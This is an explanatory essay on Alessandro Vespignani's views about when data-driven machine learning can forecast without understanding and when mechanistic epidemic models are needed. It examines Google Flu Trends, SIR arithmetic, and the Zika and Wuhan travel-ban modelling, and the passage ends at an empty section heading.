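# Alessandro Vespignani on machine learning and mechanistic models in prediction

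## When does Vespignani think a forecast can do without understanding?

Alessandro Vespignani is an Italian physicist who builds computer models of epidemics. He directs the Network Science Institute at Northeastern University in Boston, and the ISI Foundation (2024), a research institute in Turin, lists him as its president. In 2019 he and the journalist Rosita Rijtano published *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo* ("The algorithm and the oracle"), a book of about 200 pages on how scientists forecast epidemics, elections and careers, and on what people with power may do with such forecasts. Il Saggiatore's catalogue entry for *The Oracle and the Algorithm* (2019) lists translation rights sold for Chinese, Hungarian, Turkish and Romanian, but not English. The available English text is a book proposal, Vespignani and Copioli's *The Oracle and the Algorithm*, which contains a synopsis of each chapter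 and part of the introduction. The proposal's cover gives the co-author's surname as Copioli, while New Italian Books' entry for the published book, *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo* (2019), gives it as Rijtano. The proposal's wording may differ from the Italian text.

### Two ways to forecast August

Vespignani and Copioli use the temperature in August to distinguish two kinds of predictive model. People can forecast that it will be between 20 and 30 °C from the summers they have lived through, without knowing what causes the seasons. They could also start from the laws of planetary motion and the Earth's position around the Sun, and work out why there are seasons.

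A data-driven model forecasts from statistical regularities in past data, without representing what produces them. Predicting summer weather from memories of past summers is a very simple example. A mechanistic model consists of explicit rules for how a system changes, such as who infects whom. Machine learning covers the methods by which a program fits its own rules to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Vespignani presents it as a data-driven approach for systems whose cycles and associations are too complex for people to spot unaided. He calls mechanistic forecasts "generative", a usage unrelated to generative AI. However, in the abstract of a 2019 talk at the University of Turin, he applied "data-driven" to large models that he compared to those of meteorology, which do contain explicit rules.

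The August example also shows that an explanation may forecast worse than past experience. Orbital mechanics alone does not give a figure of 20 to 30 °C. That would also require accounting for oceans, winds and altitude, whereas the record of past summers gives the figure directly. The explanation is useful where there is no record to rely on. Knowing that the Earth's axis is tilted keeps someone familiar only with European summers from packing the wrong clothes for August in Buenos Aires.

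In the slides for his November 2013 talk *Forecasting Socio-Technical Systems in the Data Science Age*, Vespignani drew a related distinction. He defined a forecast as the best prediction given present knowledge of the system, and a projection as an attempt to describe what would happen under certain assumptions. Modellers often call a projection a scenario. Old temperature records support a forecast for next August, but they don't show what August would be like if the Earth's axis tilted more, because no August in the record had that tilt.

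### Data without theory

In the proposal, Vespignani credits machine learning with reading X-rays, placing online advertisements and estimating a person's risk of a disease. He says it can also predict people's political leanings, their taste in films, whether a couple is close to divorce, the success of a new novel, and how far a scientist or an artist will go. None of these tasks requires a theory of taste or marriage. The chapter on these uses is titled "How many copies will this book sell?", and the authors promised to try the methods on their own book in several national markets. The synopsis shows which tasks he thinks suit pattern-finding, but it gives no accuracy figures.

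Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, took an extreme version of this view in *The End of Theory* (2008), where he argued that the growing abundance of data was making the scientific method obsolete. The philosopher Hykel Hosni and the physicist Angelo Vulpiani reconstruct and criticize his reasoning in *Data science and the art of modelling* (2018). On their account, Anderson reasons that because Google can rank web pages without anyone understanding why one page is better than another, scientists too can stop building models and let algorithms look for correlations.

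Vespignani mentions Anderson in the synopsis of his second chapter but does not answer him there, so a reader has to piece the answer together. In the introduction, he adapts a remark by the mathematician Henri Poincaré to say that a stack of bricks does not make a house and an accumulation of data is not yet science. This is a weaker reply to Anderson than it sounds, because Vespignani and Copioli go on to say that algorithms, including machine learning, make the data useful. Anderson also wanted to run algorithms over the data, and could have agreed.

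Vespignani (2023) replies more bluntly in the slides of another talk, *Pandemics in the age of Big Data*, which are themselves undated. He lists "no dynamical understanding" and "black box" among the pitfalls of the "big data narrative", and beside them he cites an earlier paper by Hosni and Vulpiani, marked "MUST READ!". He wants researchers to understand the real-world processes that produced the data through a mechanistic approach. So he rejects the idea that data replace theory everywhere, but he still leaves many cases in which a forecaster can manage without a theory.

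### The social atom

Data about human behaviour can yield forecasts only if people are regular enough to leave patterns. Vespignani argues that they are, by analogy with physics. The individual person is a "social atom", families and workplaces are molecules, and a large society is an aggregate whose behaviour emerges from many small interactions. In his 2013 slides he credits the approach to Lundberg and Moreno, who studied social groups before him. It may be impossible to capture each person's psychology in an equation, but that matters less than it seems, since one can describe millions of people statistically without following any one of them. Nobody has to direct the group for this collective behaviour to emerge, and he likes to point out that no queen bee gives the hive its orders.

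Vespignani and Copioli write that once we treat society as such an aggregate, "90 percent of the things we do are easily foreseeable". They give no source for the number and do not say what it measures. They also infer that individual acts are foreseeable from regularity in the aggregate, which does not follow. An insurer, for example, may know quite accurately how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones.

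Even for individuals, the figure means little without a baseline, a very simple forecast that a more elaborate one should beat. "She will be in bed at three in the morning and at work at eleven" will be right on most weekdays for most office workers. If such guesses make up the 90 per cent, the remaining tenth holds much of what a forecaster would want to know, such as an illness, a resignation or the day she joins a protest. *Le migliori guardie del corpo sul mercato*, a chapter published by Einaudi, makes a similar claim, reporting that its author's laboratory tried its algorithms for measuring predictability on millions of people and that they failed on only one man. Vespignani does not cite that work, and he is less confident a few paragraphs earlier in the proposal, where he admits that we struggle to predict a traffic jam near a set of lights.

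### When the past is enough

The following four conditions under which pattern-finding should work are reconstructed from Vespignani's examples and remarks. Neither the proposal nor the slides list them.

Vespignani thinks a forecast can do without understanding only when there are many comparable past cases. August is easy to forecast because there have been so many Augusts. He brings in machine learning where repetitions are harder to find.

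The process that produced those cases must also stay the same. Vespignani tells his audience to read *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, in which Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) identify two assumptions behind any forecast from data alone, which advocates of this approach seldom state. The first is that similar premises lead to similar conclusions, which is why the forecast needs comparable cases. The second is that a system will keep behaving as it has, which is why the process must be stable.

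The way the data are collected also has to stay the same. In 2013 Vespignani warned that anyone using Twitter to predict elections or riots faces intrinsic biases and uneven sampling from place to place. He called the result a "nowcast", an estimate of the present, and complained that it lacked "generative foundations". If the mix of people who post changes, the signal changes even if the public has not. His usual example of data going wrong is Google Flu Trends, Google's attempt to track influenza through web searches.

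Finally, people's actions must not affect the process being forecast, especially when they are responding to the forecast itself. Vespignani explained this to Hibbert (2025), in *COVID data revolutionized disease projection models*, by comparing epidemics with weather: "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway." In an epidemic, however, people who take precautions change how the disease spreads.

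His own examples meet these conditions to different degrees. Millions of viewers leave records of their taste in films, but a service that recommends films also changes what people watch, and so changes the data it will learn from next. A novel's success meets the conditions less well. There are many past novels to learn from, but a publisher who believes a forecast will print and advertise accordingly, and may make it come true. A disease-risk score fitted to patients under today's treatment forecasts their risk under that treatment, but a doctor cannot use it to predict what a different drug would do. Even a forecast for August based on the average of the past thirty summers will be a little low in a warming climate.

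### How many past cases?

Hosni and Vulpiani quantify the need for comparable cases. The argument is theirs, not Vespignani's, but he recommends their paper. They consider the method of analogues, the purest form of forecasting from the past. A forecaster searches the record for a day that closely resembles today and predicts that tomorrow will resemble the day that followed it.

Poincaré proved that a bounded deterministic system will eventually return close to its present state. The mathematician Mark Kac showed that the average time to return to a region of states is inversely proportional to the probability of finding the system in that region. Suppose D variables describe the system, each ranges over a length L, and a past state matches the present one if they agree to within ε on every variable. The chance that a given past state matches is then roughly (ε/L)^D, so the record must hold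 about (L/ε)^D states to contain a match. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, give this formula and use a tolerance of 5 per cent, which makes L/ε equal to 20.

| Variables (D) | Past cases needed (20^D) | Length of record at one case a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | about 13 months |
| 4 | 160,000 | about 440 years |
| 6 | 64 million | about 175,000 years |
| 10 | about 10^13 | about 28 billion years |

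The last figure is twice the age of the universe. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani call the search practically impossible once D reaches 6 or 7. Better data do not help much, because a finer tolerance requires a longer record. Hosni and Vulpiani note that at a tolerance of 1 per cent, the record must hold about 10^(2D) cases. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz faced this problem in the 1960s when he tried to forecast North American weather from old weather maps. He concluded that the recorded history of the atmosphere probably held no truly good analogue.

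D counts the independent ways in which the system really varies, which may be far fewer than the columns in a data set. Hosni and Vulpiani show this with a simplified climate model of Lorenz's that has about twenty variables. With one choice of settings, the effective dimension was 3.1, and about a hundred past states were enough to find a match at 1 per cent; with another, it was 6.6, and at least a billion were needed. Both counts are some ten thousand times lower than 10^(2D), because the formula leaves out a constant, but the ratio between them, about ten million, agrees with the formula. The formula is therefore a better guide to how steeply the need for data grows than to the exact number of years required. Chaos, the rapid growth of small errors, is a separate problem that limits how far ahead a good match remains useful. Matches would be scarce even without chaos, as Cecconi, Cencini,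 Falcioni and colleagues had already worked out from Kac's result in *The prediction of future from the past* (2012).

Machine learning does not have to find a near-identical past case, because it can exploit structure that all the cases share. Hosni and Vulpiani therefore go too far when they conclude from the arithmetic above that a forecaster without a theory has only time series and analogues to work with. If an outcome is a weighted sum of ten variables plus a constant and some noise, a program has to estimate only eleven numbers, and a few hundred cases may be enough, even if no two are closely alike. A neural network fits much more flexible relations, but each case still carries information about a rule that applies to the others.

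Their favourite example of successful forecasting from past records is the tides, but it fits this reply better than it fits the method of analogues. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani put the effective dimension of tides at only three or four, which explains why past records predict them so well. But Lord Kelvin and George Darwin described the water level as a sum of ten or twenty regular oscillations and used past records to fix the size of each, rather than searching those records for a day that matched the present one.

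Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, compared waiting for an analogue with fitting a filter that corrects its estimate with every new reading. He used a chaotic system of three equations, also due to Lorenz, in which the forecaster observes only one variable. Waiting for an analogue took 607 steps on average at one tolerance and 1,636 when he halved it. Extrapolated to a tolerance of one in a million, the wait would be two trillion steps, whereas the filter settled to one in a million in 107. The two tolerances are not quite comparable, since one applies to the closeness of a match and the other to the filter's internal setting. The result also covers only low-dimensional systems that a linear model can approximate locally, and the filter estimates the present state faster but does not extend how far ahead anyone can forecast. Popovich also tested real records for this kind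 of structure, and a chaotic laser passed but the monthly sunspot series failed.

Under the reply's looser definition of "comparable", past cases must obey the same relation as the new one but need not resemble it. This is how machine-learned weather models can forecast an atmosphere for which Lorenz found no good analogue. But a program can learn a relation only as it held, and as people measured it, when the data were collected.

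## What did the failure of Google Flu Trends show?

Google Flu Trends was a free public service that used web searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Google ran it from 2008 to 2015. In March 2014, after a winter of large errors, Vespignani, David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and Gary King published an article in *Science* on what had gone wrong.

### From searches to doctor visits

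The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the percentage of visits that are for "influenza-like illness", meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. It publishes the figure one to two weeks late. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) tried to estimate the same figure within about a day. They were not measuring flu itself, since many people with a fever and a cough have some other infection.

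They started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the United States, and divided each count by all the searches made in the same place that week. They then tested each search term separately, in each of nine regions, with the equation

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use the term, ε is the error, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). When both shares are small, P is roughly proportional to Q raised to the power β1. If β1 is close to 1, a doubling of flu searches doubles the estimate, whatever prompted people to search.

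Ginsberg and colleagues fitted each term to three quarters of the weeks, checked how well it tracked the remaining quarter, and repeated this until every quarter had served as the test. They ranked the terms by their average correlation with the CDC's figures, then added the best ones together, stopping at 45 because that total tracked the held-back weeks best. Finally, they fitted the equation again to this total, using 128 weeks from each of the nine regions, or 1,152 data points. The average correlation was 0.97 on 42 later weeks that they had kept out of the entire procedure.

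### Too low, then too high

In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread outside the usual season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that the CDC's national figure peaked at 2.7 per cent of visits, while Google's estimate reached only 1.5 per cent and missed almost the entire first wave. Google's estimates were too low but rose and fell at the right times, so their correlation with the CDC's figures during those weeks was still about 0.95. Google's developers had chosen their search terms by correlation, which does not measure errors in the size of an estimate.

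In September 2009 Google released a new version, built with data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). This version erred in the other direction, giving estimates that were too high. According to Olson and colleagues, it put the peak in the winter of 2012–13 at 10.6 per cent, against the CDC's 6.1. The *Science* article showed that the overestimates had begun earlier, occurring in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011.

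### Fifty million candidates

"The Parable of Google Flu" gives overfitting, or fitting a model to chance patterns in past data, as one explanation for the early failure. Google had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, and some terms were likely to match even though they had nothing to do with flu.

A toy example, not taken from the *Science* article, shows how this happens. Suppose there are 20 independent observations of flu and 50 million series of normally distributed random numbers unrelated to it. The chance that any one series has a correlation with flu above 0.8 is about 1 in 88,000, so about 570 series will pass that threshold by luck. A forecaster who keeps the best 45 will match the past closely but have no information about next week.

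The example also shows that the number of *independent* observations matters. With 128 independent observations, we would not expect chance to produce even one correlation above 0.8. Google had 1,152 data points, but they were not independent, because flu this week resembles flu last week and the nine regions have winter at the same time. The record also covered only four winters, so any search that becomes popular every winter will match quite well. The four authors called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". "High school basketball" and "oscar nominations" were both among the 100 best terms, and *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) gives "Christmas" as another example of a search that can track flu.

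They also wrote that the developers had weeded out such terms ad hoc, but Ginsberg and colleagues describe an automatic cut. All 45 terms they kept were related to flu, whereas 19 of the next 55 were not. Testing on held-back weeks gave some protection against pure luck. It gave much less against confusing flu with winter, because the CDC supplied no figures outside the flu season and every test week came from an ordinary season. The model's first test on flu outside winter came in the spring of 2009.

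### When the search engine changed

The later overestimates need a different explanation, and the four authors proposed "algorithm dynamics". They meant changes that engineers make to a service, and changes in how people use it, that alter the data it produces. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, so a person who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was returning possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Either change could increase Q in the equation even if no more people fell ill.

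The four authors found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors in Google's estimates. The timing also fits, but this evidence is circumstantial because nobody outside Google could recalculate the estimates with the changes to the search engine removed.

Google's own engineers blamed heavy news coverage in 2012–13, which they thought had led worried people to search for flu. The four authors answered that the 2009 version had withstood earlier media panics, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This reply is weakened by the fact that, according to Olson and colleagues, Google had fitted that version to data up to September 2009, which included all of the first panic and the beginning of the second. Only the autumn of 2009 was a real test, although the model did pass it, with a peak of 7.1 per cent against the CDC's 7.7. News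 coverage in one winter cannot explain two years of high estimates, but it may have made that winter's error larger.

The dispute was hard to settle because Google never published its 45 search terms, and the few examples it released seemed misleading. When the four authors tried Google Correlate, Google's public tool for finding searches that match a given curve, it returned none of those examples. Without the terms, other researchers could not reproduce the estimates or find out which searches had inflated them. In a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) reported that a file labelled as the 2009 model's past estimates actually contained those of the 2008 model. They worked this out from an archived copy of Google's website after getting no answer from the company.

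### A simpler forecast did better

The authors' other charge was "big data hubris", the often unstated assumption that big data can replace traditional data collection and analysis instead of adding to them. This is an unfair description of what Google's researchers had promised. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that they had not designed the system to replace traditional surveillance and warned that panic among healthy people could inflate its estimates. The charge fits the design better, because the model did not use the CDC's latest reports to correct its estimates, even though one week's error helped to predict the next week's.

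The four authors compared Google with a baseline that used only old CDC reports and the time of year. In the follow-up, Lazer and colleagues write it as

flu(t) = α + β1 flu(t−2) + β2 flu(t−3) + β3 flu(t−4) + a term for the week of the year

where t is the current week. They also tested a combined model that added Google's estimates and its recent errors. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance from the CDC's eventual figure in percentage points of doctor visits.

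| Model | *Science* article (up to September 2013) | Follow-up (2013–14 season) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | 0.211 |
| Old CDC reports and time of year | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Both combined | 0.232 | 0.085 |

The day before the article appeared, Lazer wrote that even projecting three-week-old CDC data forward would have been more accurate than Google's estimates. By the 2013–14 season, Google had revised its model to damp sudden spikes in searches. The estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30 per cent too high, but the average error was now slightly lower than the baseline's. Thirty weeks of data were too few to show that any of that season's national differences was more than chance.

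### Does the case favour mechanistic models?

The baseline is a data-driven model, with nothing in its equation to represent infected people, their contacts or their immunity. The combined model is also data-driven, and the comparison included no mechanistic model. The article therefore shows that a simple statistical forecast beat a badly designed one that still held useful information. It does not show that forecasters need a theory of how flu spreads. The failed model used data whose meaning had changed since Google fitted the model, which breaks one of the conditions for forecasting from patterns.

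The four authors proposed combining search data with mechanistic models. They argued that searches can add little to predictions of national flu, because old CDC reports already predict it well. Search data would be more valuable for estimating flu in very small areas, which the CDC cannot practically measure everywhere. Researchers could use these estimates as the starting point for "generative" models, which would apply the rules of transmission to forecast flu months ahead.

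Later work suggests that search data are least reliable at the local level, where this plan needs them most. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019), in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, developed a method for regional tracking partly because search data are poorer for regions than for the whole country. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found much larger errors for states than for the regions containing them, especially in states with small populations. They suspect this is because Google reported rarely used terms as zero, as it does in its other search data.

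### The objection from Twitter

Some researchers thought the problem was Google's data, not online data in general. Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze made the case for Twitter in *Twitter* (2014), a letter to *Science*. They had already noted in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (2013) that news coverage increases "chatter", messages about flu that do not come from an actual infection. Restating their case in later papers, they said that anyone can obtain public Twitter posts and that their software separates posts by people who report having flu from posts that merely mention it.

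The four authors replied that they agreed about Twitter's potential, and that the faults of Google Flu Trends were not inherent in big data. Vespignani was using Twitter data in a CDC flu-forecasting contest. But the four authors shared his 2013 worry about how well Twitter users represent the population, and added that Twitter keeps changing its algorithm and that automated accounts post for whoever pays. They also cited a study in which tweets about zombies were moderately good indicators of flu.

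The objectors' own results support part of each side's case. Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014), in *Twitter improves influenza forecasting*, found that adding Twitter data to the CDC's past figures cut the error in estimates for the current week by about 30 per cent. Twitter alone did worse than the CDC's past figures in all three seasons tested. The reduction was only 6 per cent with the CDC's final, revised figures, so much of the gain came from making up for its incomplete first reports. Broniatowski and three co-authors (2015), in *Using Social Media to Perform Local Influenza Surveillance in an Inner-City Hospital*, compared Google and Twitter data with cases at a Baltimore hospital. Google's national estimates generally fitted the hospital's cases better than either Twitter or Google's estimates for the city.

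### Search-based forecasts since then

Researchers soon built models that avoided the main design faults. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that keeps updating the relation between Google's estimates and flu. Adding those estimates cut the model's error by 16 to 53 per cent, depending on how much past data the model used.

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model that combines individual search terms with past CDC figures. It re-estimates their weights every week from the previous two years of data, so a term that stops tracking flu soon loses its influence. From 2009 to 2015 the model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.61 times that of simply repeating the last CDC figure, while Google's was 2.2 times. In 2012–13 the ratios were 0.69 and 4.5. Weekly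 updating corrects gradual drift better than sudden jumps, and the model still missed the peak that winter, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an unprecedented surge in searches.

Kandula and Shaman argue that critics had judged the original service too harshly. Earlier studies mostly compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, but officials at the time had only provisional ones. Even so, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times that of the provisional figures, excluding the disastrous 2012–13 season. When Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates with recent CDC data, the error fell by 89 per cent in 2012–13 and by 44 per cent in the other seasons. The corrected estimates also improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead, cutting the overall squared error from 0.761 to 0.605, largely because they supplied an extra week of data. Kandula and Shaman add that their own search-based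 estimates had no large errors during the big outbreaks of 2017–18 and 2018–19.

*Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) forecasts hospital admissions for flu, which replaced doctor visits as the target of the CDC's forecasting contest in 2021. Admissions data arrive a week late, while search volumes are available immediately, so the study adds cleaned-up search volumes to models that forecast admissions one week ahead. It tests these models on past data from the contest. This test cannot show how future changes to Google's search engine would affect the forecasts.

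## Why does he turn to mechanistic models for interventions?

Vespignani's case for mechanistic models rests largely on interventions. A government that plans to close schools or restrict travel wants to know in advance how that will change the epidemic. In *Data Science and Epidemiology*, the abstract of a 2018 keynote, he wrote that besides predicting the next few weeks, epidemic models "provide rationales and quantitative analysis to support public health decisions and intervention plans".

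He does not explain there why a data-driven model could not do the same. His remarks elsewhere suggest the following argument, though he does not set it out in this form:

1. An intervention changes the process that produced the past data.
2. A pattern fitted to those data carries no information about a change that never occurred in them.
3. A mechanistic model has a separate term for the thing that the intervention changes, such as people's contacts, so a modeller can alter that term and run the model again.
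4. Estimating the effect of an untried intervention therefore takes a mechanistic model.

The third premise is closest to Vespignani's own words. He and Copioli describe algorithms that express a system's "operating mechanisms" and do not work "by analogy to the past". Sundar, Schwab and colleagues (2021) state the conclusion more openly in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, where they call mechanistic models necessary for studying decisions that affect how a disease spreads. The argument also has an unstated premise, that everything else in the model stays the same when the modeller changes one term.

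### An epidemic with fewer contacts

The susceptible-infected-recovered model, the simplest standard model of an epidemic, has such a term. It divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who can pass it on (I) and those who have recovered and are immune (R). Three equations describe how the groups change:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance that a contact transmits the disease, and 1/γ is the average number of days someone is infectious. When almost everyone is susceptible, an infected person infects β others a day for 1/γ days. The reproduction number R0, the average number of people one case infects at that stage, is therefore β/γ.

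Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −R0 × S/N, so S shrinks exponentially as R grows. At the end of the epidemic nobody is infected, and everyone is in either S or R. The share of people who ever caught the disease, z, must then satisfy

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

If R0 is 2.5, z is about 0.89. If people cut their contacts by 40 per cent at the start and keep them at that level, β falls by 40 per cent, the reproduction number falls to 1.5, and z falls to about 0.58.

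| Lasting cut in contacts | Reproduction number | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 89% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 80% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 60% | 1.0 | No large epidemic |

The first 20 per cent cut spares about a tenth of the population, and the second spares more than a fifth. A forecaster who had seen only the first cut and extrapolated in a straight line would expect 70 per cent of people to catch the disease after the second. The equations give a lower figure because preventing one infection also prevents the later infections it would have led to.

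Mechanistic models can also be used to estimate how the timing of a return to old habits affects an epidemic. If people resumed their old habits once the smaller epidemic had ended, 42 per cent of them would still be susceptible, and each new case would infect just over one other person. A small second wave would bring the total infected to about 62 per cent.

### Zika and living conditions

The three equations treat everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else. Vespignani's team uses a far more detailed model called GLEAM, which Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) describe in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*. GLEAM divides the world into more than 3,200 areas, most of them centred on airports, and uses travel records to move simulated people between them. Similar rules of infection apply within each area, with an extra stage for people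 who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. Chance affects the results, so the team runs the model many times.

In early 2016, before the Rio Olympics, the team adapted this approach to Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can damage the brains of unborn children. Vespignani and Copioli recall that in the first results 80 per cent of the population caught it, which he thought far too high. He decided that the model failed to account for living conditions. A person in a city-centre flat, or in a house with fly screens, is less likely to get bitten than someone in a poor suburb. That summer the team released much lower estimates of about 15 per cent of people in Brazil, 10 per cent in Puerto Rico and 8 per cent in Colombia, according to Northeastern Global News' *Underreporting of Zika is rife; researchers project epidemic's spread*.

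Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018) make the correction in *Quantifying the risk of local Zika virus transmission in the contiguous US* by giving each infected traveller a probability of exposure to mosquitoes, based on wealth and living conditions where that traveller lives. Cameron County in Texas received far fewer infected travellers than New York City, but its travellers were more likely to be exposed to mosquitoes, so the two places had comparable numbers of travellers who could start an outbreak. Because exposure is a separate term in the model, a modeller could lower it to estimate the effect of better housing.

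Adding a factor after seeing an unwelcome result can be a form of overfitting by hand. The team had some protection against this because it set the exposure probabilities using earlier outbreaks of mosquito-borne disease in populations without immunity. Vespignani and Copioli also say that later events confirmed the new estimates, but case reports could hardly confirm them, because most infections were never recorded. Vespignani estimated that up to 80 per cent of infected people had no symptoms and that only a third of the others saw a doctor and got a diagnosis. On those figures, about one infection in fifteen would appear in the records.

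Independent estimates support the direction of the correction better than its exact size. In *Leveraging multiple data types to estimate the size of the Zika epidemic*, Moore, Oidtman and colleagues (2020) combined several kinds of case data from 15 countries and put the share infected at between 8 per cent in Peru and 36 per cent in Ecuador. *High Zika Virus Seroprevalence in Salvador, Northeastern Brazil* reports antibodies in 86 per cent of 55 poor tuberculosis patients but only 49 per cent of 39 university employees. These groups are small and differ in health as well as income. Still, his correction assumes such a gap, and 80 per cent was evidently possible among the poor of a badly hit city.

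### The Wuhan travel ban

On 23 January 2020 China stopped travel in and out of Wuhan, where COVID-19 had first appeared. Chinazzi and colleagues, with Vespignani as senior author, estimated the effect by comparing the epidemic under the ban with a counterfactual in which there was no ban.

They began each simulated epidemic with 40 infections in late November 2019 and ran the model with many values of R0. They then gave most weight to the values that best reproduced the infected travellers whom other countries had detected by 23 January. This gave an R0 of 2.57, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.37 to 2.78, and infections that doubled every 4.2 days. Finally, they ran the model with and without the travel ban.

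By 22 January the simulated epidemic had infected about 117,600 people in Wuhan and 7,500 elsewhere in mainland China. The ban therefore came too late to contain it. The ban made no noticeable difference in Wuhan and delayed the epidemic in the rest of the mainland by about three days, or three to five according to the article's summary. It had a larger effect abroad, where imported cases fell by 77 per cent in early February before rising again as infected people travelled from Shanghai, Beijing and other cities.

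The team also simulated cuts in international travel to and from mainland China, combined with reductions in transmission that might come from isolating cases early and people behaving more cautiously. The table shows how many cases the rest of the world would have been importing from mainland China each day by 1 March.

| Transmission in mainland China | 40% less travel | 90% less travel |
|---|---|---|
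| Unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| Reduced by 25% | 26 | 5 |
| Reduced by 50% | Under 10 | Under 10 |

Cutting transmission by a quarter and travel by a modest amount worked better than a drastic cut in travel alone. This is because infections that double every 4.2 days grow tenfold in about 14 days (4.2 × log2(10)), so two weeks of growth cancel out a 90 per cent cut in the number of travellers.

The team checked the model in two ways. Cases exported after 23 January, which the team had not used to fit the model, agreed with the scenario in which transmission halved. Simulated infections also had a correlation of 0.74 with reported cases across Chinese provinces. But a correlation does not test the size of an estimate, as the Google case showed, and the model produced about four times as many infections as China had reported. Chinazzi and colleagues attributed the difference to undetected cases.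 Neither check could directly test the model's estimates of what would have happened without the ban, because there were no observations of that scenario.

In 2026 Vespignani and others made a similar comparison for the football World Cup in North America. Lessler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Why epidemic risk at the 2026 World Cup may not be what you think*, screened 77 pathogens and found almost no added risk to the United States for 63 of them. The counterfactual was an ordinary June. According to ACCIDDA, a disease-modelling centre that published the method, the main scenario assumed 20 per cent more travellers from the competing countries, and other scenarios assumed 10 and 35 per cent more. Northeastern Global News (2026) reported that dengue had one of the larger increases in risk, while the increases for measles and mumps were slight.

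### "Non sono previsioni"

Vespignani separates such exercises from forecasts most firmly in slides for the Italian parliament, *Analisi e intelligence epidemiologica nelle prime fasi della pandemia*. The slides are undated but probably accompanied his appearance on 25 March 2025 before the parliamentary inquiry into Italy's handling of COVID-19 (Senate, *Resoconto stenografico n. 27*, 2025). A statement on the hearing from Fratelli d'Italia, a party critical of general lockdowns, attributes to him two complaints that also appear in the slides, about misjudged risk and poor communication with the public.

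According to the slides, forecasts cover one to four weeks, get worse further ahead, and need constant revision as information arrives. Scenarios "non sono previsioni !!!" ("are not forecasts"). They rest on assumptions about what people and governments will do, and usually run from a worst case to an optimistic one. The range should contain what may happen without predicting it exactly. In 2016 he drew the distinction slightly differently, calling the Zika results "projections" because too little was known about the disease and its past spread. The slides emphasize more what nobody can know about future decisions.

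The Wuhan study shows why it matters whether a projection is called a forecast or a scenario. The model projected that, if transmission stayed unchanged, the city's epidemic would peak in the first week of March. Tian and colleagues found in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days of the COVID-19 epidemic in China* that the epidemic in Hubei, the surrounding province, peaked on 4 February. The projection would have been badly wrong as a forecast, but it was not wrong as a scenario, because China had reduced transmission.

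This defence can also make a scenario too hard to refute. In the slides, the worst case is the recommended benchmark for measuring the "success" of the other scenarios, but an exaggerated worst case would make almost any policy look successful. A fairer test is to wait and then find the scenario whose assumptions came closest to what people did, and compare its numbers with what happened.

Behaviour makes the worst case especially hard to estimate. As Vespignani's comparison with umbrellas implies, an epidemic, unlike rain, depends on what people do about it. This limits the analogy with meteorology that he drew in the 2018 keynote. It is also a problem for mechanistic models, because frightened people reduce their contacts without a government order. A counterfactual that keeps β constant will then overstate both the epidemic and the benefit of the policy. He told Hibbert that putting behaviour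 into the models is "very difficult", and his team took this up in a 2025 study.

### Four kinds of modelling

Hofman, Watts and ten colleagues, including Vespignani, make a more general form of the argument in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They sort research by whether it aims to predict an outcome or to understand particular causes or features, and by whether conditions stay as they were in the data or change.

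| | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| **Focus on causes or features** | Descriptive: how many people in each district have flu? | Explanatory: does closing schools reduce transmission? |
| **Focus on outcomes** | Predictive: how many will see a doctor next week? | Integrative: how many will see a doctor if schools close? |

The flu examples are illustrations that do not come from the article. Google Flu Trends was a predictive model that became less accurate when conditions changed. The Wuhan study is integrative because it predicts outcomes under a policy that was not in the earlier data. Emma Arseki explains in a summary for the University of Pennsylvania that Hofman and colleagues also want researchers to label their work by its place in the scheme. With such a label, a reader would know not to use a predictive model to choose a policy.

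However, the scheme classifies questions and does not specify which type of model must answer them. An integrative question requires a model that still works when conditions change. Explicit transmission rules are one way to build such a model, but the scheme allows others.

### Effects without a full mechanism

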